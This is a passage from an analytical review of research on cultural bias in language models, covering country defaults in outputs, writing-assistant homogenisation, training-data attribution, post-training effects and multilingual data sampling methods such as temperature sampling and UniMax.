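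The increase for the United States disappears once you exclude missing answers. The base models gave no usable country for 243 of the 1,320 questions on average, compared with 13 for the post-trained versions. Among questions with a usable answer, the United States' share fell from 28% to 26%, while Japan's rose from 14% to 26%. The combined share of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Italy fell from 45% to 35%. On this measure, post-training made the models' examples less Western, though it also concentrated them on fewer countries.

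Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave them a prompt with worked examples, two of which named countries. They treated any answer that repeated those countries as missing data. The different prompt could explain some of the change, but three post-trained Olmo models still leaned towards Japan and the United States when given the same prompt.

The openly published Olmo models allow a closer look because they include versions from several stages of training. These are the shares for Japan and the United States (US), again counting only questions with a usable answer:

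| Model | Base | After training on example answers | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Japan 5%, US 8% | Japan 12%, US 49% | Japan 13%, US 45% |
| OLMo-2-32B | Japan 5%, US 19% | Japan 28%, US 30% | Japan 17%, US 29% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Japan 5%, US 26% | Japan 32%, US 17% | Japan 37%, US 13% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Japan 5%, US 26% | Japan 37%, US 17% | Japan 34%, US 26% |

Every model changed most when developers trained it on example answers, but the models moved in different directions. OLMo-2-7B moved mostly towards the United States, while both Olmo 3 models moved towards Japan and, at that stage, away from the United States. Post-training therefore has no fixed effect on which country a model picks, and the effect may depend on the example answers. The study doesn't establish why models so often shift towards Japan.

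### Does "Western-centric" still fit?

In most of the 24 languages, the most common choice was a local country, and the most common foreign country overall was Asian. These results don't fit a simple account in which models write about the West by default.

Western countries as a group were still mentioned more often than Japan. Excluding each language's own countries, Japan averaged 577 mentions per language and the United States 414, but the United States, France, Italy, Germany and Britain together averaged 848. Those five countries together also beat Japan in six of the eight models. Japan's lead over the United States depends on a few widely used languages. In the 22 languages that are official in neither country, Japan came first in 11 and the United States in the other 11.

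Most other countries were mentioned far less often. Brazil averaged 82 mentions, Mexico 77 and Egypt 56. This pattern would be better described as centred on a few culturally famous countries than as Western-centric.

Counting countries also can't show whose point of view an answer takes. An American looking for an interesting example of etiquette might well choose Japan and describe it as an outsider would. A model that picks Japan could likewise be reproducing a Western interest in Japan rather than a Japanese outlook, so the count is compatible with the Western lean in survey answers. It does show that a developer who measured only the West's share of examples could miss a large imbalance, or make it worse by replacing American examples with Japanese ones.

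### When a default does harm

A skewed default is not necessarily harmful. A neutral prompt may have no correct culture, and Naous and colleagues note that Arabic speakers living outside the Arab world may want a model to reflect the culture around them. Someone who asks about religion and gets an answer about Japan is probably not harmed. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues did not measure effects on real tasks, so their main result shows only that the default is skewed.

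Countries are missing for nearly a third of the questions in Hausa, which could be more serious if it means that the models failed to answer. But the researchers checked the automatic country-listing by hand only in English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque, so some of the failures in Hausa may come from the listing step.

Ignoring context the user has supplied is a clearer fault. If someone mentions prayer and the model suggests beer, the answer is wrong whatever default one prefers. The bias scores are only indirect evidence of this fault, because they compare probabilities for items the model might never write.

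CAMeL also tests models on tasks where bias could do more direct harm. Many of the models recognised Western place names in Arabic text better than Arab ones, with gaps of up to 20 points on a 100-point accuracy score. Nearly all were more likely to misclassify a sentence as negative when it contained an Arab item. A company that used such a model to sort customer reviews could therefore serve Arab customers worse.

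This pattern did not carry over to Asian languages, where the models performed differently on Western and local items but didn't consistently favour the West. Camellia found that Llama and Gemma tended to link Western items with negative sentiment, and that the models were generally better at extracting local items than Western ones from a passage. In Japanese, Qwen was 19 points more accurate with local items than with Western ones, but in Vietnamese, Llama was 14 points less accurate with local items.

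Stories can also do harm by demeaning people. When Naous and colleagues asked models for stories about characters, giving only a name for each, the word "poor" was more common for Arab names and "wealthy" for Western ones. Stories about Arab characters often opened with a birth "into a poor and modest family", which spreads a stereotype when a model keeps repeating it.

### Writing with AI suggestions

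Unlike these tests, the experiment in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) involved people using a model. The participants were 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had all lived only in their own country. Each wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some were randomly assigned to write alone, while the others received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

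The first food suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. The researchers treat this as Western bias, although sushi is another example of Japan appearing unprompted. In preliminary trials, GPT-4o switched to Indian suggestions once the text included some Indian context, but participants had to supply that context themselves.

Both groups wrote faster with AI. The average time per text fell by 35% for Indians, from 278 to 180 seconds, and by 30% for Americans, from 232 to 161 seconds. The difference between the two reductions was not statistically significant.

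Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Americans gained more, because Indians wrote fewer words per second for each suggestion they accepted. This is weak evidence. Indians accepted more of the suggestions they saw (25%, against 19% for Americans), which lowers their figure even if both groups saved the same amount of time. Indians also wrote more slowly without AI, which lowers their figure further because it uses total writing speed rather than the improvement in speed.

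The evidence that Indians had to edit more is also weak. They changed a suggestion in 63.5% of texts, and Americans did in 59.4%. To test this gap, the researchers resampled the same data 100 times and treated the results as separate observations, which can make a very small difference look significant. The variation between those samples implies a margin of error larger than the gap. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the suggestions sped Indians up less than Americans.

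The effect on style is more convincing. The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then measured how similar the lists were. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it, where 1 means identical. Texts also became more alike within each country, so part of the effect is that everyone moved towards the model's style. But AI moved Indians' writing further towards that of Americans writing alone than it moved Americans' writing towards that of Indians writing alone, though both shifts were small.

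A simple classifier correctly identified the writer's country 90.6% of the time for text written without AI suggestions and 83.5% for text written with them. For the emails, whose prompts didn't mention culture, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Grammar correction doesn't seem to explain the drop, since the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

Some of the change is visible in the texts. One Indian participant writing without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. A participant using AI wrote about family gatherings, gifts and a time of "happiness and warmth". Writers without AI described regional biryani recipes and side dishes, whereas those with AI more often used stock words such as "rich" and "aromatic".

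The evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about is weaker. Sushi appeared in three Indian texts written with AI and none written without it, but the share of Indians who wrote about Christmas barely changed, from 3 of 24 without AI to 5 of 36 with it. Thirteen of the 24 Indians who wrote alone chose an Indian public figure, compared with 16 of the 36 who wrote with AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

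The loss of detail is the experiment's best evidence of harm to users, because a text about one's own festival is worse if it could describe almost any festival. But it doesn't prove that the writers were worse off. Different people wrote with and without AI, so we don't know what the AI users would have written alone. The closing survey covered their backgrounds and values, but not whether they liked the result.

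## Does the training data cause the lean?

Training data probably explains much of what models get wrong about particular cultures. There is weaker evidence that it explains the values models express, and a culture's share of the data predicts neither well. The most direct test would be to train the same model twice, changing only the cultural make-up of the pretraining text. None of the studies below did that, so the strength of their evidence depends on what each one compared.

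### Three kinds of evidence

A correlational study compares things that differ in several ways at once. If models answer most like people in countries that produce a lot of web text, the cause could be the text, those countries' wealth, or the fact that many of the people who build models and rate their answers live there.

Attribution traces a particular output to the training documents from which the model could have learned it. This is more specific than a correlation, but it does not show that the model would have answered differently without those documents.

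In a controlled intervention, researchers change the data, hold everything else fixed and measure the effect. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) treats each source's share of the pretraining data as a variable to intervene on, like the dose of a drug. Retraining a model for every candidate mixture is often infeasible, so developers rely on small trials and rules of thumb instead.

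Varying post-training takes less compute than varying pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes a way to separate their effects. Researchers train each of two pretrained models on each of two sets of example answers, then repeat the training with different random seeds to see how much the results vary by chance. If a model shows the same bias whichever set it is trained on, pretraining is the likelier source. The study tests cognitive biases, such as overvaluing a certain outcome compared with a probable one, but the same design would work for cultural biases.

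Many researchers settle for comparing two released versions of a model, one from before a change in training and one from after. This is closer to an intervention than a correlation across unrelated models, but developers usually change several things between versions.

### What each stage of training contains

*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) examines public datasets from each stage of training. The team, at the Canadian company Cohere, used the company's Command A model to tag 5.6 million samples for cultural content, subject and the place they describe. Cultural content includes facts about a culture, social norms, preferences, stereotypes and mentions of things such as food and holidays.

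The last column of this table adds up four of the subjects they tagged:

| Stage | Dataset | Samples with cultural content | Samples about maths, code, science or technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65% | 12% |
| Example answers | Dolci Instruct | 12% | 67% |
| Preferences between answers | UltraFeedback | 18% | 39% |
| Reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% | 98% |

The researchers describe a steady narrowing from pretraining onwards, but the share of cultural content rises from 12% in the example answers (Dolci Instruct) to 18% in the preference data (UltraFeedback). UltraFeedback has less cultural content in total only because it is much smaller. Its share is higher mostly because mathematics makes up 4% of its samples, compared with 42% in Dolci Instruct.

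Subject matter explains only part of the drop in cultural content after pretraining. If Dolci Instruct had the same mix of subjects as CulturaX but kept its own rate of cultural content within each subject, about 26% of it would be cultural, still far below 65%. Part of the remaining difference may come from the tagging, because a longer text has more room to mention something cultural, such as a festival. The model read whole pretraining documents of up to 5,000 tokens, but only the user's side of the post-training data, which can be a one-line request.

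The tags are also broad and somewhat unreliable. 95% of translation requests are tagged as cultural, whatever the text is about. Agreement between the model's culture tags and the majority of three human annotators was 0.27 in English, 0.61 in Hindi and 0.11 in Traditional Chinese, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The annotators did not agree much with one another either (0.24 to 0.57, depending on the language). Errors of this size could easily affect the comparison between 12% and 18%, but they are unlikely to explain a fall from 65% to under 1%.

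The tags for place were much more reliable, at 0.85 or higher in every language checked except Korean. In both CulturaX and Dolci Instruct, the country that appeared most often in cultural content was India, not the United States. The sampling may have contributed to India's lead in CulturaX. Sahu and colleagues took 100,000 documents in English and 10,000 in each other language, which favours a country with many written languages and makes English far rarer than it is on the web. Within the English documents, the United States came first with 18%, followed by India with 8% and Britain with 4%. But India also led in Dolci Instruct, which they did not sample this way.

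If models simply leaned towards the places their data mentions most, India's lead would be hard to reconcile with the survey results. However, the tag records which place a text is about, not whose point of view it takes. Counting countries in models' answers has the same limit.

These results describe the data and are not evidence on their own of any effect on models. The team also ran fine-tuning experiments, but those tested a remedy. The results do make more plausible the explanation that post-training contains too little cultural material to give a model many chances to correct what it learned about cultures in pretraining.

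### Tracing dinner and clothes to documents

*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) connects a model's output to its training text. The researchers used OLMo-7B, an early model from the Allen Institute for AI, because its pretraining data is public and searchable. They gave it openings such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, he probably likes to eat" for 110 cultures, along with similar openings about clothing, and collected 300 completions per culture and topic. Another model then listed the foods and clothes in each completion.

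For each item, they looked for documents that could have taught the model to connect it with the culture. A document usually qualified if it mentioned both within 2,048 tokens, the most that OLMo-7B processes at once, and mentioned that culture at least as often as all others combined. They then calculated a contribution score:

contribution score = documents linking the item to the culture / all documents containing the item

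They classed an item as memorised for a culture if that culture's score for the item was at least 2.6 standard deviations above those of the other cultures. By this measure, miso soup was memorised for Japan and pho for Vietnam.

The model memorised more items for cultures that appeared in more documents, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. It memorised at least one food for 97 of the 110 cultures, but at least one garment for only 45.

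Part of that correlation comes from how the score is calculated. The denominator is the same for every culture, so the score compares how many qualifying documents each culture has. A culture with more documents overall will tend to score higher, even if the model has learned no more about it, so the correlation probably overstates how much document counts matter. Still, people from eight of the cultures largely agreed with the results when asked which items were typical of their own culture, particularly for clothing, so the classification is not arbitrary.

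Memorised items were also rare in the output, making up about 4% of responses for food and under 1% for clothing. Generic items, such as chicken, rice, jeans and shirts, made up 79% of responses for food and 91% for clothing. Nearly all the generic clothes appeared at least 1,000 times more often in the training data than the memorised ones. When the model had learned little about a culture, its usual error was therefore to give generic answers.

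In about 11% of responses for food and 4% for clothing, the model instead borrowed from another culture. It tended to borrow from cultures with many documents on the topic and, at least for food, to do so for cultures with few. This is close to what the training-data hypothesis predicts. But in the four examples that Li and colleagues studied in detail, the model borrowed from a neighbour or near neighbour, not a Western country. It gave Japanese kimonos to South Koreans, Indian biryani to Pakistanis, Brazilian churrasco to Chileans, and the hijab, whose association with Iran it had memorised, to Saudis. Not all of these are mistakes, since biryani is everyday food in Pakistan.

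The study is good evidence that how often words and cultures appear in pretraining data shapes a model's defaults. It relies on attribution, though, and the researchers did not test the result by removing documents and retraining the model. It also covers only two topics and one small model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

### When more text does not help

Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found that a model handles things better the more often they appear in its training text, as a simple data-share account predicts, but only up to a point.

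A larger version of the CAMeL test covers 58,086 Arab and Western items in both Arabic and English. In one task, the model has to find the item in a passage, such as the dish somebody cooked. Because the English passages are translations of the Arabic ones, the test shows whether a model's trouble with Arab items depends on the language.

For Llama 3.3, it mostly did:

| Item | Arabic text: Arab items | Arabic text: Western items | English text: Arab items | English text: Western items |
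|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 81% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Women's names | 63% | 77% | 100% | 99% |
| Sports clubs | 69% | 79% | 93% | 96% |
| Food | 84% | 85% | 96% | 98% |
| Drinks | 83% | 78% | 99% | 98% |

The model could pick out Arab places and names almost perfectly in English, but something about reading them in Arabic made the task harder. Lack of exposure to those places and names therefore does not fully explain the difficulty.

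Naous and Xu then counted how often each Arab item appeared in mC4, a public collection of web text which they used as a proxy for the models' undisclosed training data. In Arabic, accuracy was poor for items that appeared fewer than ten times, as expected when data is scarce. It was highest for items that appeared between about 1,000 and 100,000 times, and dropped sharply for those that appeared more than a million times.

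The very common items were often also ordinary words. The Arabic word for the rice dish makloube, for example, also means "flipped". Western names written in Arabic letters seldom have a second meaning. Among frequent Arab place names, most models found nearly 90% of those with one meaning, but even the largest model found barely 70% of those with several. Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% for countries where many place names are also everyday words. It was highest for countries such as the Comoros, whose place names mostly come from another language.

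Other languages that use the Arabic script add to the problem. For example, the name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane matches the Persian word for "weight". Models did worst on names they process as a single token, especially if the token has several meanings. A model with a very large Arabic vocabulary has more such tokens, and the effect was clearest in ARBERT, a model trained only on Arabic.

This evidence is correlational because the researchers compared words without changing any training data. Still, they ruled out some other explanations by comparing the same items in two languages and different place names within one language. A shortage of data could explain the results for rare items. For common ones, adding more ordinary Arabic text might not help, because it would contain more uses of the word to mean "flipped" as well as more mentions of the dish. The finding concerns only accuracy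 and would not explain why a model's survey answers resemble those of Swedes.

### Adding a language

If data causes the lean in values, a model trained on more Arabic should answer more like people in Arab countries. AlKhamissi et al. (2024) tested this in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, using 30 questions from the World Values Survey. They matched 303 Egyptian respondents with 303 Americans of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. They then asked each model to answer as each respondent would, in Arabic and in English.

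They gave partial credit for near misses. On a question with k ordered options, where the person chose y and the model chose ŷ, the score is:

score = 1 − |ŷ − y| / (k − 1)

With four options, being one step off scores 0.67. They left out cases in which the matched Egyptian and American had given the same answer, so the average reflects how well a model captures what differs between them:

| Model | Main training languages | Fit with Egyptians | Fit with Americans | Gap |
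|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Mostly English | 48.6 | 64.9 | 16.3 |
| Llama 2 Chat | Mostly English | 46.3 | 63.1 | 16.8 |
| AceGPT | Llama 2 Chat with further training in Arabic and English | 47.8 | 52.8 | 5.0 |
| mT0-XXL | A more balanced mix | 45.9 | 55.5 | 9.6 |

Llama 2 and AceGPT are the most useful pair to compare because AceGPT is Llama 2 with extra training. That training shrank the gap between the model's fit with Americans and its fit with Egyptians by 11.8 points, but 10.3 of those points came from a worse fit with Americans and only 1.5 from a better fit with Egyptians. The smaller gap is therefore not strong evidence that the training data causes the lean, since a model that answered at random would probably also have a small gap.

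Other figures are more favourable. When the questions were in Arabic, the fit with Egyptians rose from 44.7 to 49.5, although it fell slightly in English. When only exact matches are counted, the fit with Egyptians rose from 24.5% to 29.7%, just above AceGPT's fit with Americans (27.7%). So the further training probably taught the model something about Egyptian answers, especially when the questions were in Arabic. Because the study is a before-and-after comparison, it cannot separate the effect of Arabic text from everything else AceGPT's developers did.

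The result is less encouraging for mT0-XXL, which had a more balanced mix of languages but the lowest fit with Egyptians of the four models. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that fitting many languages into a model of limited size hurt its performance. mT0-XXL also differs from the others in too many ways for the comparison to be strong evidence. All these scores measure how well a model can imitate a described person, and may not reflect the values it expresses when it isn't asked to play a role.

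Evidence from India is more clearly negative. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models that developers had trained or adapted for Indian languages with six general ones, including GPT-4o. One test of values used the ten questions of the cultural map, and another used 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ. Two more tests covered everyday practices, such as whether a guest in India may eat with the left hand.

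Across these tests, the Indian models fitted Indian answers no better than the general models did. The average American was closer to Indian values than any of the Indian models. In some cases, a model fitted Indian norms less well after regional training than before. When 115 Indians wrote short texts with AI suggestions, the Indian models pushed their writing towards Western or exoticised descriptions much as the general models did.

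These results count against the idea that adding Indian-language text is enough to correct the lean. They are weaker evidence about pretraining, because several of the Indian models were built from general models and kept whatever those had learned. Hindi text also need not be about Indian life, particularly if it was translated from English. Agarwal and Sitaram's team attribute the results to a shortage of culturally grounded data, especially in pretraining. That is a reasonable interpretation, but they did not test it by varying the pretraining data.

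### Language ability and local values

A model's skill in a language is another rough sign of how much of that language it has learned from. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether models that are better at a language also come closer to its speakers' values. They asked models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese to imagine how several random people would reply to a topic, and didn't name a country in the prompt. They correlated the share of imagined people in favour of each topic with the share in the World Values Survey and European Values Study.

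Their statistical model has this general form:

fit = a + b × consistency + c × language ability

Here a varies by model, and c has a separate value for each language and model family. Consistency is the correlation between a model's repeated answers on the same topics. If cultural fit improved with language ability, c would be positive for every language and model family.

The relationship between language ability and fit was positive for Google's Gemma models. For three OpenAI models, it was clearly positive only in English (0.11), close to zero in Danish (0.009) and negative in Dutch (−0.19). The published version of the study added the OLMo models, whose results were also mixed. The consistency of a model's answers predicted fit better than its language ability did. This is partly unavoidable, because random variation in the answers weakens their correlation with anything.

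The Dutch and Danish results are especially hard to explain by each language's share of the training data alone. In Dutch, five of the six models from Google and OpenAI fitted American values better than local ones, but in Danish only three did. Dutch has far more speakers than Danish and more text on the web, so one would expect the reverse.

This evidence is correlational and rests on few models. Each slope for the OpenAI models depends on only three models, which differ in post-training as well as language ability. Denmark and the Netherlands are also rich Western countries, whose values differ less from American ones than Egyptian or Nigerian values do. Rystrøm and colleagues show that models with better language ability do not reliably match local values more closely. Cultural data could still have an effect, since a model can learn good Danish from text that reveals little about what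 Danes believe.

### What post-training changes

Some of the lean may enter after pretraining. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) made before-and-after comparisons using nine models built on Llama 2 or Mistral, taken from different stages of training.

In one test, models had to guess the secret word from transcripts of a game in which a player describes a word without saying it. The players were American, Indian or Nigerian speakers of English. The base models did about equally badly for all three groups. After training on example answers, one version of Mistral gained 29 percentage points on American conversations, 20 on Nigerian ones and 15 on Indian ones. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.

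Post-training improved the model for everyone, including Indian speakers, but it also widened the gap in quality. Preference training added much less to that gap.

For other languages, the effects followed the data more closely. Tülu 2's example answers were supposed to be in English, but 13% were in other languages. After training on them, the model improved at reading comprehension in all nine languages tested. Zephyr's example answers were 99.9% English, and it got worse in six of the nine languages on a task that involved finding an answer in a passage. Both models got worse at this task in Bengali, which was almost absent from Tülu's examples and entirely absent from Zephyr's. These results suggest that the language of the examples matters, but the two models started from different base models, so it may not be the only cause.

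The researchers also compared the models' answers to 245 opinion questions with those of people in seven countries. Before post-training, Llama 2 was 2.5 points closer to Nigerians than to Americans, but the post-trained version, Llama 2 Chat, was 3.5 points closer to Americans. Llama 2 was already 0.3 points closer to Americans than to Jordanians and 1.4 points closer to Americans than to Chinese people, and post-training widened these gaps to 4.5 and 3.1 points. The gaps between Americans and Germans or Australians did not change significantly. The other models followed a similar pattern.

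Post-training may therefore create much of the lean in values, but some of the shift could come from models learning to give definite answers, which makes an existing lean visible. A base model may spread its probability fairly evenly over the options because it hasn't learned to answer questions. It would then look most like whichever population is most divided, without having absorbed that population's views.

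The results for Starling suggest that the lean comes from pretraining. Its developers trained it with a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, whose scores strongly favoured some countries over others. On 554 questions such as which country has the best flag, the reward model ranked countries much as American adults did in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Starling did not pick up these preferences, and its ranking stayed close to those of other models built on Mistral. Ryan and colleagues conclude that on topics missing from post-training, a model keeps the preferences it learned in pretraining.

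Post-training data is also training data, and its source is not always obvious. For three of the four chat models in the study, the preferences came from GPT-4 rather than from people. A developer anywhere who uses such data could give a model GPT-4's lean without adding any Western web text.

### Models built in China

Chinese models look like a natural experiment, since their developers presumably use more Chinese text and Chinese raters. Kan and colleagues found that Western models put autonomy first, while Chinese models put harmony first. They attribute the difference to both pretraining and human feedback, but the summary of their four-page paper does not describe a test of either cause.

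Other evidence suggests the difference is limited. Several Chinese-built models landed in the self-expressive half of the cultural map, alongside American ones. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues compared models from both countries with people in China and the United States, and reported that American values persist in the Chinese models. The difference and the persistence of American values could both be real if Chinese developers' data shifts a model's priorities without removing a lean it gets from English text or from other models' answers.

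A developer's country affects how its models are regulated as well as what data they are trained on. Chinese companies must register generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launching them to the public, and 611 services had been registered by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. The article cites a study of 145 politically sensitive questions, in which Chinese models refused to answer 30% to 60% of the time and Western models at most 3%. Regulation is a more likely cause of that difference than the share of Chinese text in pretraining. It could also affect how models talk about harmony and autonomy, so comparing Chinese and Western models cannot isolate the effect of data.

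## How does targeted sampling change what a model learns?

Targeted sampling gives a group more influence on training. A developer can collect new examples from the group, repeat existing ones, or reweight them by multiplying their loss by some factor. All three methods can change the average loss in the same way, but only new examples give the model more information about the group.

### New data, repeated data and heavier weights

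In the earlier worked example, group A supplied 90% of the data and said yes 80% of the time, while group B supplied 10% and said yes 30% of the time. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 answers, 900 from A and 100 from B. To give the groups equal influence, a developer could collect 800 more answers from B, use each of B's answers nine times, or multiply B's loss by nine. In every case, training now minimises:

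R = 0.5 R_A + 0.5 R_B

The minimum moves from q = 0.75 to q = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55.

| | Original shares | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability of yes | 75% | 55% |
| Gap from group A | 5 points | 25 points |
| Gap from group B | 45 points | 25 points |
| Mean log loss for A | 0.507 | 0.638 |
| Mean log loss for B | 1.057 | 0.738 |
| Mean log loss at the original 90:10 mix | 0.562 | 0.648 |

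Equal shares help B a lot and hurt A somewhat, but 55% is wrong for both groups. A model that always gives its most probable answer would still answer yes to everyone. Its answer would change to no only if B supplied more than 60% of the data, and that answer would be wrong for most of A.

The model still can't serve both groups well without a clue about who is asking. If the existing answers from group B lack that clue, it can come from new answers from B but not from repeating the old ones.

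New data also makes the estimate for B more accurate. If B's true rate of yes answers is 30%, the rate in a random sample of 100 answers will typically be off by about 4.6 percentage points (the standard error, √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100)). With 900 answers, the typical error is 1.5 points. Repeating or reweighting the original 100 leaves it at 4.6, because if 35 of them are yes, so are 35% of the copies. Copying one description of a Malian wedding nine times likewise adds no customs that the original left out.

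### Sampling languages by temperature

Developers of multilingual models have long repeated text in smaller languages. The usual method is temperature sampling, which gives a language with n documents a share of the training draws proportional to n^α:

share of language l = n_l^α / Σ n_k^α

The sum runs over all languages. With α = 1, each language keeps its natural share, and with α = 0, all languages get the same share. The temperature is τ = 1/α, so a higher temperature makes the shares more equal.

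If one language has 1,000,000 documents and another has 10,000, the smaller one has about 1% of the total. With α = 0.3, the document counts are rescaled to 1,000,000^0.3 = 63.1 and 10,000^0.3 = 15.8, so the smaller language gets 15.8 / 78.9, or about 20% of the draws. In a training run with as many draws as there are documents (1,010,000), about 203,000 draws come from the smaller language, so the model processes each document in that language about 20 times.

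Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023), in *UniMax*, list the temperatures that developers chose for five well-known multilingual models. This table applies them to the two languages above:

| α | Models that used it | Smaller language's share of draws | Times each of its documents appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (natural shares) | 1% | 1 |
| 0.7 | mBERT, XLM-E | 4% | 4 |
| 0.5 | XLM | 9% | 9 |
| 0.3 | XLM-R, mT5 | 20% | 20 |
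| 0 | (equal shares) | 50% | 50 |

A developer could instead draw documents at their natural rate and multiply the smaller language's loss by about 25. *Upsample or Upweight?* (2024) proves that the two methods are equivalent when each training step uses the whole dataset. In practice, each step uses a small random batch. With batches of 100 documents, 37% will contain nothing in the smaller language, and in the rest a single document in that language may count 25 times as much as one in the larger language. With repetition, a typical batch has about 20 documents in the smaller language, each with normal weight.

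Reweighting therefore produces noisier updates than resampling, and the difference grows with the temperature. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) also found that resampling worked better in several kinds of prediction task. Reweighting is still useful when a developer cannot easily change which examples enter a batch, but it is a risky way to give a very small group more influence.

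### How much repetition is too much?

In mC4, a public collection of web text, English has about 92,000 times as many characters as Yoruba. With α = 0.3, the ratio in training falls to about 31, but only because the model processes the Yoruba text repeatedly. Chung and colleagues calculate that in a training run of a trillion tokens, text in the smallest languages is repeated more than 100 times.

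A model that processes the same text this often starts to memorise it instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. This is called overfitting, and it shows up as a rising loss on text held back from training. In Chung and colleagues' experiments with Yoruba, the "Large" model showed no obvious overfitting, the next size up showed a little, and the biggest showed a lot. When they trained for longer, the Large model overfitted too. Heavy repetition also makes a model more likely to reproduce private information from its training text.

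Their alternative, UniMax, divides the training draws as equally as possible without repeating any language more than N times. The developer starts with the smallest language and does the following for each language in turn:

1. Divide the remaining draws equally among the remaining languages.
2. If that would repeat the current language more than N times, give it exactly N passes through its text. Otherwise, give it the equal share.
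3. Subtract those draws from the total and move on to the next language.

Suppose a third language has 300,000 documents, N is 4 and there are 1,310,000 draws. An equal split would give each language about 437,000 draws, but the 10,000-document language is limited to four passes, so it gets 40,000. The other two get 635,000 each, although one has over three times as much text as the other. UniMax therefore treats large and medium languages more equally than temperature sampling does, but it can give the smallest ones fewer draws.

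On a question-answering test in nine languages, UniMax did better on average than natural shares or α = 0.3 at all three model sizes. The differences were sometimes small. In a longer run, UniMax scored 83.1, compared with 82.8 for α = 0.3 and 81.2 for natural shares. English made up 47.7% of training for the largest model with natural shares and 1% for the UniMax model, but the first was only about 1% better in English. A developer can therefore greatly reduce the share of English with little loss of performance in English, at least on this test.

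The best cap is less clear. Chung and colleagues got their best result with no repetition, although caps of 5 and 10 did almost as well. An older rule of thumb allows about four passes, but it comes from experiments in which all the training data repeated. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models on a limited amount of text in a language such as German or Swahili, or on a subject such as mathematics. They mixed this with plentiful English web text that never repeated. The best number of repetitions for the limited text rose to between 15 and 20, because the fresh English text delayed overfitting.

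They describe the falling value of repeated text with this formula:

effective data = D × (1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁)))

Here D is the amount of unique text, r is the number of passes over it and r₁ is a constant estimated from the experiments. If r₁ were 10, for example, 20 passes would be equivalent to one pass over about 9.5D of unique text, and no number of passes could be equivalent to more than 11D. Collecting more unique text has no such limit, and it lowered the loss predictably at every model size.

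Sedova and colleagues' largest model had 805 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They also found that larger models overfit sooner and do best with fewer repetitions, so 20 passes may be too many for a leading model. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives some evidence from a larger model, with 21 billion parameters (about 1 billion active for any one token) and 200 languages. A formula that ignored repetition made its largest errors for languages with heavily repeated text, and accounting for repetition reduced the average error from 0.28 to 0.17.

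Repeating data also repeats its flaws. When Chung and colleagues examined one version of mC4, only 40% of the documents labelled as Marathi were well-formed Marathi. Half were in other languages, and the rest were not language. A model trained on 20 repetitions of that collection would learn mostly from text that isn't well-formed Marathi.

### What adding languages costs

A model has a limited number of parameters, so each language added to its training may leave less room for the others. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured it as part of 774 training experiments, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. With K languages, N parameters and D training tokens per language, they estimate the loss for a language as:

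loss = L₀ + c₁ × K^0.11 / N^a + c₂ × K^(−0.04) / D^b

The constants L₀, c₁, c₂, a and b come from the experiments. The positive exponent, 0.11, means that a model needs more parameters to handle more languages equally well. The negative exponent, −0.04, means that each language needs slightly less text of its own when the model can also learn from others.

Under Longpre and colleagues' formula, a model would need 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total to cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any. That is 32% less text per language, but about 3.8 times as much computation. The formula assumes that every language supplies the same amount of text, and it does not account for repeated text. The requirements are probably higher in practice, because the languages not yet included tend to be those with the least text.

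Training on one language does not help all others equally. English was among the five most helpful training partners for 19 of 30 languages, and pairs that shared a script generally did better together than pairs that did not. Longpre and colleagues' formula for predicting loss includes the help from specific other languages, whereas *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, by He, Benhaim and colleagues, proposes that the loss for a language family depends only on that family's share of the data. When Longpre and colleagues tested both formulas on mixtures that had not been used to fit them, their own explained 82% of the variation in loss and He and colleagues' explained 70%.

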